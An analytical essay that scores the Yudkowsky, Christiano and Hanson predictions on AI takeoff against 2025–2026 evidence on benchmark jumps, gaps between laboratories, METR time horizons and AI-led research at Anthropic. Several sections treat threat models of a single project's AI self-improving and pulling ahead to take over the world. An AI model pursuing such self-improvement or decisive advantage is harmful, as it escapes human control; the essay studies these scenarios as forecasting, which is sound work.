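ARC Prize nonetheless calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. Its judgement carries weight because it ran the tests and has watched many models play. But ARC Prize had measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July, so the step on the standard harness was from 30% to 63% in six weeks, rather than from near zero.

### Why a score can leap while ability moves steadily

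A percentage score can't go below 0 or above 100, so it has to flatten at both ends. The usual model in test theory is the logistic curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

where *p* is the chance of a right answer, *a* is the system's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the problem. Suppose ability rises by two units each year, starting four units below the difficulty.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain |
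|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |

Ability rises by the same amount every year, and each yearly rise multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 7.4, but the scores rise slowly at first and then jump. The jump is sharper when all the problems are about equally hard. If the curve of score against ability is twice as steep, the scores over the same five years are 0.03%, 2%, 50%, 98% and 99.97%.

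To check the steep rises, we can convert each score to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), draw a straight line through two earlier scores, and extend it to predict the last one.

| Benchmark | Scores used for the line | Prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 and June 2026 | about 95% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May and November 2025 | about 79% | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March and July 2026 | about 65% | 62.7% |

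All three final scores are close to the line. On FrontierMath, the final score of 97.6% is 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set, one more than the line predicts. Adjusting the first score for the faulty problems barely changes the prediction. On this evidence, GPT-6 Astra continued the existing trend of very fast gains.

There are good reasons not to lean on this too hard. Any rising series looks smooth on some scale. If a model went from 2% to 98% in a week, a defender of continuity could say that its ability had risen by eight units and that eight units a week was the new trend. The defence only means something if the scale was fixed beforehand. Log-odds are a standard choice, but the two points behind each line were chosen with the final score already known. ARC-AGI-3 also fits the model badly because its score isn't a share of right answers. It compares the number of moves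 a system needs with the number people need, and under the rule ARC Prize published at launch it squares the ratio, so a system that takes ten times as many moves gets 1% for that level. Halving the number of wasted moves can therefore almost quadruple a low score. (Some claims about "emergent" abilities in language models have similarly turned out to depend on all-or-nothing scoring.)

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better check. It kept rising at about its earlier rate through Astra's release, which suggests that capabilities overall did not improve as suddenly as scores on ARC-AGI-3.

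Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the percentages are what matter. An AI that finds a proof 98% of the time is far more useful to someone who needs it than one that finds it 2% of the time, even if some underlying ability rose steadily in between. Steady growth in ability leads to a smooth impact only if the tasks people care about vary widely in difficulty, so that AI becomes able to do them at different times. Tasks across the economy as a whole probably do vary that much, but the particular tasks on which a takeover or self-improvement would depend may not.

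### Whether the fields were crowded

Applying Christiano's exception for neglected fields requires a count of who was working on each benchmark before scores rose, and nobody has published a proper one. ARC-AGI-2 comes closest to having one, because over 1,400 teams entered ARC Prize's public contest on it in 2025, which offered more than $1 million in prizes. The best team scored about 24% under tight limits on computing, and by then Google's general model had reached 45%.

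So this field was not neglected in the ordinary sense, although one could argue that $1 million is tiny beside the cost of a leading model and that few of the teams had the means to compete. The winning models came out of general language modelling, which in 2025 was far more crowded than the 2021 language modelling that Christiano had put near the crowded end of his list. The exception therefore doesn't cover ARC-AGI-2, whether the field is defined as work on the benchmark or as general language modelling.

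FrontierMath is similar. Hardly anyone could practise on its problems, since Epoch AI keeps most of them private. But if the field is hard mathematics for language models, then OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, some of the best-funded groups in the world, were all competing in it. Any of them would have been glad to announce the record.

Christiano has a stronger claim to the exception on ARC-AGI-3. The full benchmark was new in March 2026, so few groups could have spent long on it, and there was no history of slow progress for a jump to interrupt. Like the Atari test he dismissed in 2021, it has almost no economic value. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But every large laboratory was trying to build AI that explores, plans and remembers over a long task.

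Yudkowsky had complained about this kind of flexibility. He said that if a large jump happened, Christiano's view had to "either defy or excuse" it, and that if the excuse was neglect, the final step to AGI could also come from a neglected line of work. Christiano answered that his view made jumps more or less likely but never impossible, though he agreed that it depends on world-changing AI coming from the mainstream.

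The benchmarks support him on that last point. These records all came from the general models of large companies, or from systems built on them, rather than from a small group with a strange idea, and in each case a rival had come close to the same result a few months before. The exception for neglected fields therefore helps Christiano very little, and his best defence of the steep rises is that they were steady on a reasonable scale and came from where he expected.

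### What outside forecasters expected

The fairest test is a benchmark that someone chose before its scores changed. In September 2021 Cotra proposed that Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, but they never made the bet.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned predictions on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a forecasting company, and published them in August 2021. The best score on MATH, one of the four, was then 6.9%. The median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and about 50% for June 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%, three years ahead of the forecast.

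Cotra had expected Christiano to forecast MATH from the way scores rose with model size. The researchers who made the benchmark did this and concluded that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to reach 40%. Minerva had 5.4 × 10¹¹. Christiano would also have allowed for late rises on hard problems, so his forecast would surely have been less extreme, but it is still hard to see how he would have predicted 50% within nine months.

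Google's PaLM, the general model on which Minerva was based, scored 8.8%. Further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics raised the score to 33.6%, and taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 50.3%. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% with one attempt per problem, beating a PaLM model more than 60 times its size. This was a big break in the relation between size and performance, which Christiano and Cotra counted as evidence for Yudkowsky.

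The exception for neglected fields applies here. The MATH benchmark was 15 months old, nobody had raised the published record since its release, and solving school competition problems wasn't worth much money. Training a model on relevant text is also a very ordinary idea, so this gain illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint that people can always say afterwards that a surprise was predictable.

The results on Steinhardt's other three benchmarks were less dramatic. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%. Video recognition came in slightly above its forecast, and resistance to deliberately misleading images slightly below. Suppose Yudkowsky had given each of the four benchmarks a 20% chance of a large upward break within the year and Christiano had given 10%. Yudkowsky then gains about half a bit on Christiano if only MATH counts as a break, and about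 1.7 bits if MMLU counts too. The later rises on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI can't be added to this score, because they are famous for being steep and came largely from the same progress in reasoning models.

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict AI progress on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the mathematics olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual results about a 10% probability, and subject experts gave them about 25%. These misses are weaker evidence of jumps than the 2022 miss on MATH. After Minerva, MATH scores rose in several steps and passed 90% in 2024, so the forecasters mostly underestimated how fast scores would keep rising.

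Forecasts over a few months have done better. In late October 2025, when the record on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 13%, Manifold's users gave a 50% chance that the year's best score would be between 10% and 20%. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%. If progress came mainly from unpredictable leaps, short-range forecasts should fail about as badly as long-range ones, but one successful forecast made two months ahead is weak evidence compared with the forecasts on MATH.

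Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize guessed that AI would need many more moves than people even on the games it could solve, but with OpenAI's harness, Astra took fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now thinks the pattern is nearly binary, in that once a leading model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. This looks like a threshold within each game, which the average over many games hides.

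### Whether the climbs are getting shorter

ARC-AGI is also relevant to Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would pass through the human range faster and faster. The best score on the first version rose from about 20% in 2020 to 76% in December 2024. Scores rose from 3% to 85% in nine months on ARC-AGI-2, and from 0.5% to 63% in just over five months on ARC-AGI-3.

Christiano had said that climbs like these would take "years rather than decades". He offered to forecast how long AI would need to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an olympiad medallist. Minerva scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam in 2022, when the latest national average was 57%. AI reached olympiad gold three years later, in July 2025, as he expected, but the climbs on the two later ARC benchmarks took months.

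The comparison somewhat overstates Yudkowsky's success. ARC Prize designs each version around what current models can't do. Laboratories now start working on each version as soon as it appears, whereas few people paid attention to the first one for years. Christiano might also have extended the trend towards shorter climbs, as Yudkowsky foresaw. If Yudkowsky had put 80% on the climbs continuing to shorten and Christiano 60%, Yudkowsky would score 0.4 bits more than Christiano.

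## Scoring the predictions about gaps between laboratories

The two camps also disagree about whether takeoff will be local, meaning that one project leaves the rest of the world behind. In a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson found it hard to accept that a machine built by a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go, within weeks, from usually losing to one person to being able to take over the world easily. He couldn't see how one project could innovate so much faster than everyone else combined.

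| Speaker | Date | Claim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 16 November 2008 | Leaks and shared standards let competitors copy the best | Right among the leading companies |
| Hanson | 4 December 2008 | "worldwide rather than local jumps" | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 3 December 2008 | Self-improvements "will definitely stay put" if AI projects have incompatible designs | Condition not met |
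| Yudkowsky | 3 December 2008 | "a single coherent cognitive system" will probably take off alone | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 14 September 2021 | "Deepmind alone" can build such complicated systems without an example | No lasting lead for DeepMind |
| Yudkowsky | 15 September 2021 | The decisive system may be "a weird prototype off to one side" | Open, with no sign of one |
| Christiano | 14 September 2021 | With hundreds of billions invested, "it is hard to pull ahead" | Right so far for AI models |
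| Christiano | November 2021 | Whatever leads to transformative AI will be "in the mainstream" | Open, but true of today's leading models |

### Why they expected large or small gaps

In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Gaps grow when competitors have unequal resources, when past wins make the next win easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they buy from one another. He thought farming and industry had produced smaller gaps than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more. He therefore expected a worldwide jump, unless the barriers to sharing turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees.

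Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors but thought sharing would be very hard for AI projects. Two AIs that learned about apples separately would in effect store that knowledge in different languages. Trading improvements would be harder still between AIs with different designs, so each would keep its own gains. He added that easy sharing would not save humanity, because the AIs would then improve as a group while human brains stayed the same.

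In 2021 he made a more economic argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano, using the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that can be known but few people know. He argued that if the path to AGI is a secret of this kind, somebody could spend $1 billion on computing for it before anyone else had spent $100 million. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was building anything like it. He could also imagine the path to AGI lying in an area where many companies were already racing to invest, but thought that less typical of the history of technology.

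Christiano expected the leading projects to have already found the easy improvements, and large coalitions to beat small ones. He did not believe in the "weird powerful prototype". He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. No jump that abrupt has happened, and even the increase in capital spending that the largest firms plan for this year is far less than tenfold.

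### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 had the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for nearly as long. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At the recent rate of progress, the best score rises by only about two points in seven weeks.

The turnover partly reflects how often companies release models. If four equally good companies each released a model every 28 weeks, at evenly spaced times, the lead would change every seven weeks. The lead would not change this often if one company were far ahead of the other three, unless that company held back its best work.

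Companies that publish their models' weights (the numbers a network learns in training) are a little further behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models had trailed the best models by about three months until October 2025, and by about four months since January 2026. In late 2024 it had put the lag at about a year. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, a somewhat larger gap. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of the smaller models that trail the leaders.

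These delays are short by historical standards. Hanson reports that Bostrom expected the delays between AI projects to resemble the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The release is a good test of how long one company can keep a new method to itself. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and described its training only in general terms, but it told competitors that the approach worked and that scores kept rising with more training and more time spent on each answer.

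DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview, it released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method. OpenAI had released the full o1 on 5 December. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a US mathematics contest and o1 scored 79.2%, so on that measure DeepSeek caught up with the full o1 in less than seven weeks.

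The gap looks longer if we count from OpenAI's internal work. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. If Q* was an early version of the method behind o1, OpenAI led by about 14 months. Four months is therefore a good estimate of how long competitors needed after OpenAI revealed the approach, but not of OpenAI's lead.

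### How advances spread

Google published its transformer design, so every laboratory had access to it. The leading US companies now publish much less about their methods, but several Chinese companies still describe theirs in detail.

Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. By late 2023 all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google, although one later returned.

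Companies can also train a model on text written by a better model. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Rewarding the model for correct answers, as it had done with R1, brought it to 47% on the mathematics contest, while training it on R1's written solutions brought it to 73%. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not done so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. How much this helped R1 is unclear.

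Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about incompatible designs is weaker now that models read and write human language, because one model can learn from another's text whatever its design. Most of the strong open models are also variations on the transformer, so they don't meet his condition of completely incompatible designs. He was right, though, that AIs can't easily exchange their internal concepts, and companies still train most of their major models from scratch.

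Competitors sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a report on its own reasoning model on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Neither company had to wait for the other's paper, although their discoveries were not fully independent because both knew that OpenAI had already built such a model.

Shared suppliers narrow the gaps further. Nvidia sells similar chips to most of the laboratories, so an improvement in its chips helps nearly all of them, except where US export controls limit sales to China.

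Nvidia's lead counts against Christiano. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he predicted that Nvidia could not keep charging so much more than its chips cost to make, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He offered to use TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, for comparison. Nvidia's shares fell slightly more than TSMC's over the following year, but by the end of 2025 they had risen about eightfold since the conversation, while TSMC's had risen about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 65% to over 70%. One company can evidently stay ahead for years in an industry with enormous investment. Yudkowsky had called the size of Nvidia's lead "pretty un-Paul-ish" at the time, and he deserves some credit for noticing it, though he made no prediction of his own.

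### DeepMind's know-how and the small group

Yudkowsky was thinking of AlphaFold 2 when he said that only DeepMind could build such complicated systems without an example to follow. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2's results in late 2020, and by July 2021 a University of Washington group had published a program that approached its accuracy. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, and a start-up and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released programs of similar accuracy four and six months later, respectively. These groups had DeepMind's example to follow, so their programs don't contradict what Yudkowsky said, but they suggest that such know-how gives a lead of months.

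It also mattered less than he expected. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from making a fairly simple design much larger, and OpenAI did this first even though Google had invented the design. Yudkowsky may well have been right that DeepMind was unusually skilled in 2021, but he was wrong if he meant that this skill would keep it ahead.

Yudkowsky's idea that a single group might spend ten times as much as anyone else on the right path has a precedent in language models. In 2020, when training a leading model cost only millions of dollars, GPT-3 used almost ten times as much computation as Google's T5, the largest earlier model in OpenAI's comparison. The pattern did not repeat at the scale Yudkowsky named. Training runs were probably reaching $1 billion in 2024, but by then OpenAI had spent over $100 million on GPT-4, and Stanford University's AI Index estimated that Google had spent $191 million on Gemini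 Ultra.

Yudkowsky also thought powerful AI would probably come from a small group. The teams behind leading models have tended to grow instead. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, while Google's 2025 paper on Gemini 2.5 had more than 3,000. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it built R1 with only a few hundred people, but it was following OpenAI's lead and had access to thousands of chips.

A better candidate for Yudkowsky's small group is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. It planned to release no product before building a superintelligence, and by early 2025 it had raised billions of dollars with about 20 employees. Outsiders could not judge such a company's progress from benchmarks or revenue. Christiano could answer that a company with that much investment is hardly neglected. The expectation about small groups remains open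 because nobody has yet built the kind of AI it concerns.

### A race among a few companies

Hanson was right about leaks, but AI looks more concentrated than the broad economy he had in mind. In his 2014 review, he imagined someone in the year 1000 who pictures a blacksmith forging "industry" as a single weapon. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions and operates in thousands of places. AI has also needed many inventions, but only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model. Hanson's list of factors includes unequal resources and the advantage of past wins, which help explain this concentration.

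A close race is more fragile when it has few competitors. If two of three closely matched companies merge, stop or lose access to chips, competition may disappear quickly. Yudkowsky could also argue that a world with three or four leaders is much closer to a world with one leader than to a world with thousands.

The continuity camp can reasonably reply that a few strong competitors are enough to stop any one of them from getting far ahead. Christiano predicted an industry with enormous investment, and his prediction didn't depend on small firms keeping up. The shortage of competitors therefore counts much more against Hanson's picture than against Christiano's.

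### Models the public can't see

Release dates can hide a large private lead. The real gap between two companies is the gap between their releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower did. If the follower releases a matching model four months after the leader, but the leader had held its model back for six months and the follower for one, the real gap is nine months.

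OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so its lead probably lasted longer than the public record suggests. The public record has become less reliable in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) describes results from another model that outsiders can't test. Companies also offer some of their strongest models only to selected customers.

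Laboratories that are behind also keep models secret, which can make the public gap larger than the real one. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, 18 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but had finished training it a year earlier. The gap between GPT-3's publication and the end of Gopher's training was only about seven months. If all the leading companies hold back models for similar periods, the public gaps are about right. Only an independent inspector with access to several laboratories could find out whether they do.

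Holding models back also costs a company sales. Hanson argued that a project that isolates itself stops others from building on its gains but gives up the revenue it needs to grow. This objection is strong against a company that never sells anything, like the imaginary UberTool of 2008, but weaker against one that sells last year's model while using a better one internally.

The public record slightly favors the continuity camp. Suppose Christiano and Hanson would have put 85% on no company keeping a clear public lead for more than a year between 2024 and 2026, and Yudkowsky 60%. Christiano and Hanson would then gain half a bit over Yudkowsky. The frequent lead changes and the short lag of open-weight models shouldn't count separately, because both largely reflect the same spread of methods between laboratories. Companies may also have had leads they didn't make public, which is a reason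 to count less than the full half bit.

### Whether a four-month lead could become decisive

Yudkowsky's claim about locality concerns a phase in which an AI rapidly improves itself, and we can't infer from today's close race what would happen then. A lead of a few months matters much more when progress is faster. If AI output doubles every d months and the follower stays four months behind, the leader's output is 2^(4/d) times the follower's.

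| Doubling time of AI output | Advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 week | over 100,000 times |

A close race can therefore turn into a local takeoff even if the leader's lead in time over its competitors does not grow. This is the best reason not to treat the small gaps of 2024 to 2026 as refuting Yudkowsky.

The continuity camp can answer that competitors would also catch up faster, because they would have their own AI researchers. If the lag shrank in proportion to the doubling time, the advantage would stay at 1.3 times however fast progress became. Hanson similarly argued that feedback from better software gives a project little advantage if it works nearly as well outside the project as inside.

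The lag would probably shrink, but not in full proportion. AI could help competitors rediscover a method or write the code for it faster, but it could do much less to speed up building data centres and obtaining chips. A leader could also stop competitors from imitating its model's outputs by no longer selling access to the model. If output doubled every week, a two-week lag would give the leader a fourfold advantage, whereas a competitor four months behind would still have almost 80% of the leader's output if the doubling took a year.

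## Scoring the predictions about agents and automated AI research

A lead of a few months matters most if AI starts to speed up AI research. Christiano expects AI systems that are mediocre researchers to be extremely valuable for years before any runaway growth. Yudkowsky's guesses for that period range from an hour to a couple of years.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
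| Christiano | 2018 | AI mediocre at improving AI comes well before AI that is great at it | Mediocre AI researchers exist, great ones don't yet |
| Yudkowsky | September 2021 | The gap between the two may be a month or an hour | Open |
| Yudkowsky | September 2021 | AI doing all AI research sounds like something "after the end of the world" | Open, though AI does part of it |
| Christiano | 2022 | When AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar AI will create at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year elsewhere | Condition not met |
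| Christiano | 2018 | People will probably be alarmed before incredibly powerful AI arrives | Partly right so far |
| Yudkowsky | September 2021 | Society will react as it did to Covid, without doing what worried people want | Mostly right so far |

### What counts as automating research

Christiano's marker is an AI system that makes people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI. Yudkowsky asked whether an old, narrow chip-layout algorithm would qualify if the resulting chip let people write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said no, because the whole field has to move twice as fast with its real bottlenecks still in place. Yudkowsky pointed out that a single human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, might then keep the field from ever reaching the marker. Christiano accepted that he would have been wrong in that case.

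Christiano imagined that once AI takes over the research, doubling times would shrink from six months to three and so on, which adds up to only one year. He therefore also allows for a very fast ending. The most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible was a version of this with no earlier effect on the physical economy. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about where the acceleration starts. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it can double its ability in ten seconds, when it could already overtake them at one doubling a year.

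Christiano also expected a steady fall in the time an AI would need to improve itself explosively. He and Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 would not do this however long it ran. Cotra suggested that their real disagreement was about what happens when the required time first becomes finite. Yudkowsky thinks it will immediately be short, while Christiano thinks it will start long and shrink. As far as anyone knows, it is still infinite for every existing system, so nobody can plot the trend and the prediction remains unscored.

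Yudkowsky was sure that AI would take off once it was well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century. His confidence was lower the further an AI fell below that level. Today's agents are far enough below it in some respects that their failure to take off is only weak evidence against his view.

Soares of MIRI went further in 2022, telling Christiano that his view did not depend on self-improvement. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had earlier confused the self-improvement threshold with others, such as whichever one humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. Without the need for self-improvement, the view is more plausible, but even a long, gradual automation of research wouldn't refute it.

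### METR's time horizon

The most widely used measure of AI agents is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

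| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, or one doubling every four and a half months. Published estimates of the doubling time vary a lot with the starting date.

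| Period or source | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Later estimates | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The later estimates come from Anthropic, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured the horizon at 80% success. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. AI would get there in January 2027 at the fastest rate in the table and in February 2028 at the slowest.

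The estimated trend depends on the choice of tasks as well as the dates. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR (2026) reports that the time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, although the models themselves had not changed. The trend remains, but the new testing methods shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, so the estimate should not be treated as precise to its second digit.

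One explanation for the horizon's faster growth since 2024 is that companies began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This spending could rise very quickly because it started low. Once it makes up a large share of total spending, it can't keep growing faster than the total, and the horizon might return to slower growth. In that case, the fast rate would be a temporary effect of new spending, not an early sign of AI improving itself.

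### The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. METR's time horizon estimates for the two models, 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, differ by a factor of 2.25, or about 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, that increase should have taken 104 days, so Opus 4.6 was one month ahead of trend. At one doubling every 131 days, it should have taken 153 days, so Opus 4.6 was almost three months ahead.

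METR corrected its method in March 2026, between publishing the two figures, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR had first estimated Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. If the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 figure in the same proportion, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about 1.4 doublings, and Opus 4.6 was two to four months ahead.

Either way, the jump is well below one year of progress, the threshold suggested earlier for AI. But METR's original range for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 hours to 98. The bottom of that range is hardly any progress over 320 minutes, while the top is over four doublings, which would put the model 10 to 16 months ahead. The range is so wide partly because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the model. Its success rate also falls very slowly with task length. METR's original curve put it at 50% on tasks of 14.5 hours, 80% on tasks of about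 one hour and, if extended, 95% on tasks of about three minutes. This is one reason people still check the work of agents that can sometimes finish a two-day job.

The problem got worse with Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" could mean 17 hours or several hundred. It gave a similar warning about its figures from June 2026. METR seems to have published no horizon since then for the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. The lack of a figure isn't evidence of anything unusual about them, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR measures some models only after a long delay and never measures others.

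The record up to early 2026 therefore shows fast growth without a large jump, which both men would have expected from an established trend. It can't rule out a later jump. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

### AI-written code

AI laboratories report that AI writes a very rapidly growing share of their code. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted, and by April 2025 it put the share at well over 30%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

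These are claims by companies that sell coding tools, and outsiders can't check them. They are also poor measures of speed. A model may write more lines than a person would for the same job, or code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, and an engineer may spend hours deciding what to ask for. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is not a current estimate, but the trial is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

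Christiano correctly predicted the form this automation would take. In 2022 he noted that older MIRI writing had imagined an AI with something like a visual cortex for code, which would make it far better at programming than at other things. He expected AI to do research in a fairly "dumb" way, by trying many things in small steps and relying heavily on human methods and oversight. Coding agents work roughly like this. They write in ordinary programming languages, run the same tests people do, and try again when something fails.

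He predicted the pace less well. In 2021 he suggested that Codex's annual revenue might start at under $10 million and double every year. Even starting from $10 million in 2022, that gives $160 million in 2026, but the run rate of Claude Code alone was over 15 times that by February. Yudkowsky had offered to bet on "literally anything else but that", and would have won. But a bet on every other outcome is easy to win, and he had also said that five years of stagnation wouldn't surprise him. He deserves a little credit for explicitly allowing for a massive leap that programmers everywhere would adopt.

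### AI-led research

Anthropic's research index comes closer to what the two men were arguing about. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work in August. The figure for February was under 1%. "Leads" here means that Claude carries the work forward while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so Claude was in effect helping to grade Claude, and the company has an interest in the answer. (Which way the interest runs is less obvious than usual, because a high figure impresses investors but also invites regulation.)

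Even if we accept the 26%, the effect on speed would be modest. If the work Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much work. Supervision takes time, so the real gain should be smaller unless AI also speeds up the other 74%. To double output this way, Claude would have to lead half the work without supervision. More output also doesn't mean proportionally faster progress, because experiments need computing power and faster researchers may spend longer waiting for chips.

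This agrees with Anthropic's own finding that AI has not produced a sustained twofold acceleration of the company's progress. That finding is also self-reported, but it is the most relevant to Christiano's marker and a useful check on the 80% and 26% figures.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a rare outside test. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and the judges may have been harder to please because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, the agents are a good example of what Christiano meant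 by mediocre, since they could build and run the experiments but couldn't produce a result that specialists accepted.

It also lends some support to his guess that AI would become superhuman at many tasks, perhaps 15–60% of them, before it became superhuman at AI research. By September 2026 AI could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, which few mathematicians could do. One of Soares's allies in the 2022 exchange had argued that science often "clicks", and that an AI able to do one science would have the machinery for all the others. That may still happen with AI research, but so far AI has been slower to get good at choosing problems than at solving well-posed ones.

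How much credit Christiano gets depends on when we start counting. If AI became valuable for AI research in early 2025, when coding agents spread through the laboratories, then about 20 months have passed without a takeoff, much longer than Yudkowsky's month. Yudkowsky could answer that these systems are still not even mediocre at the kind of self-improvement he had in mind. He could add that Christiano's own marker for the start of the period is AI doubling the pace of research, which nobody has shown.

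We can roughly score the predictions on a narrower outcome, in which AI does a substantial part of the research at a leading laboratory while the world otherwise continues as usual. Yudkowsky had said that he wouldn't be surprised by a powerful prototype whose predecessors had never automated much AI research, because they weren't useful enough or large companies hadn't adopted them. If Christiano had given the outcome an 80% chance and Yudkowsky 50%, Christiano would score 0.7 bits more than Yudkowsky. Halving that lead would be sensible, because the main evidence is a company's rating of its own work.

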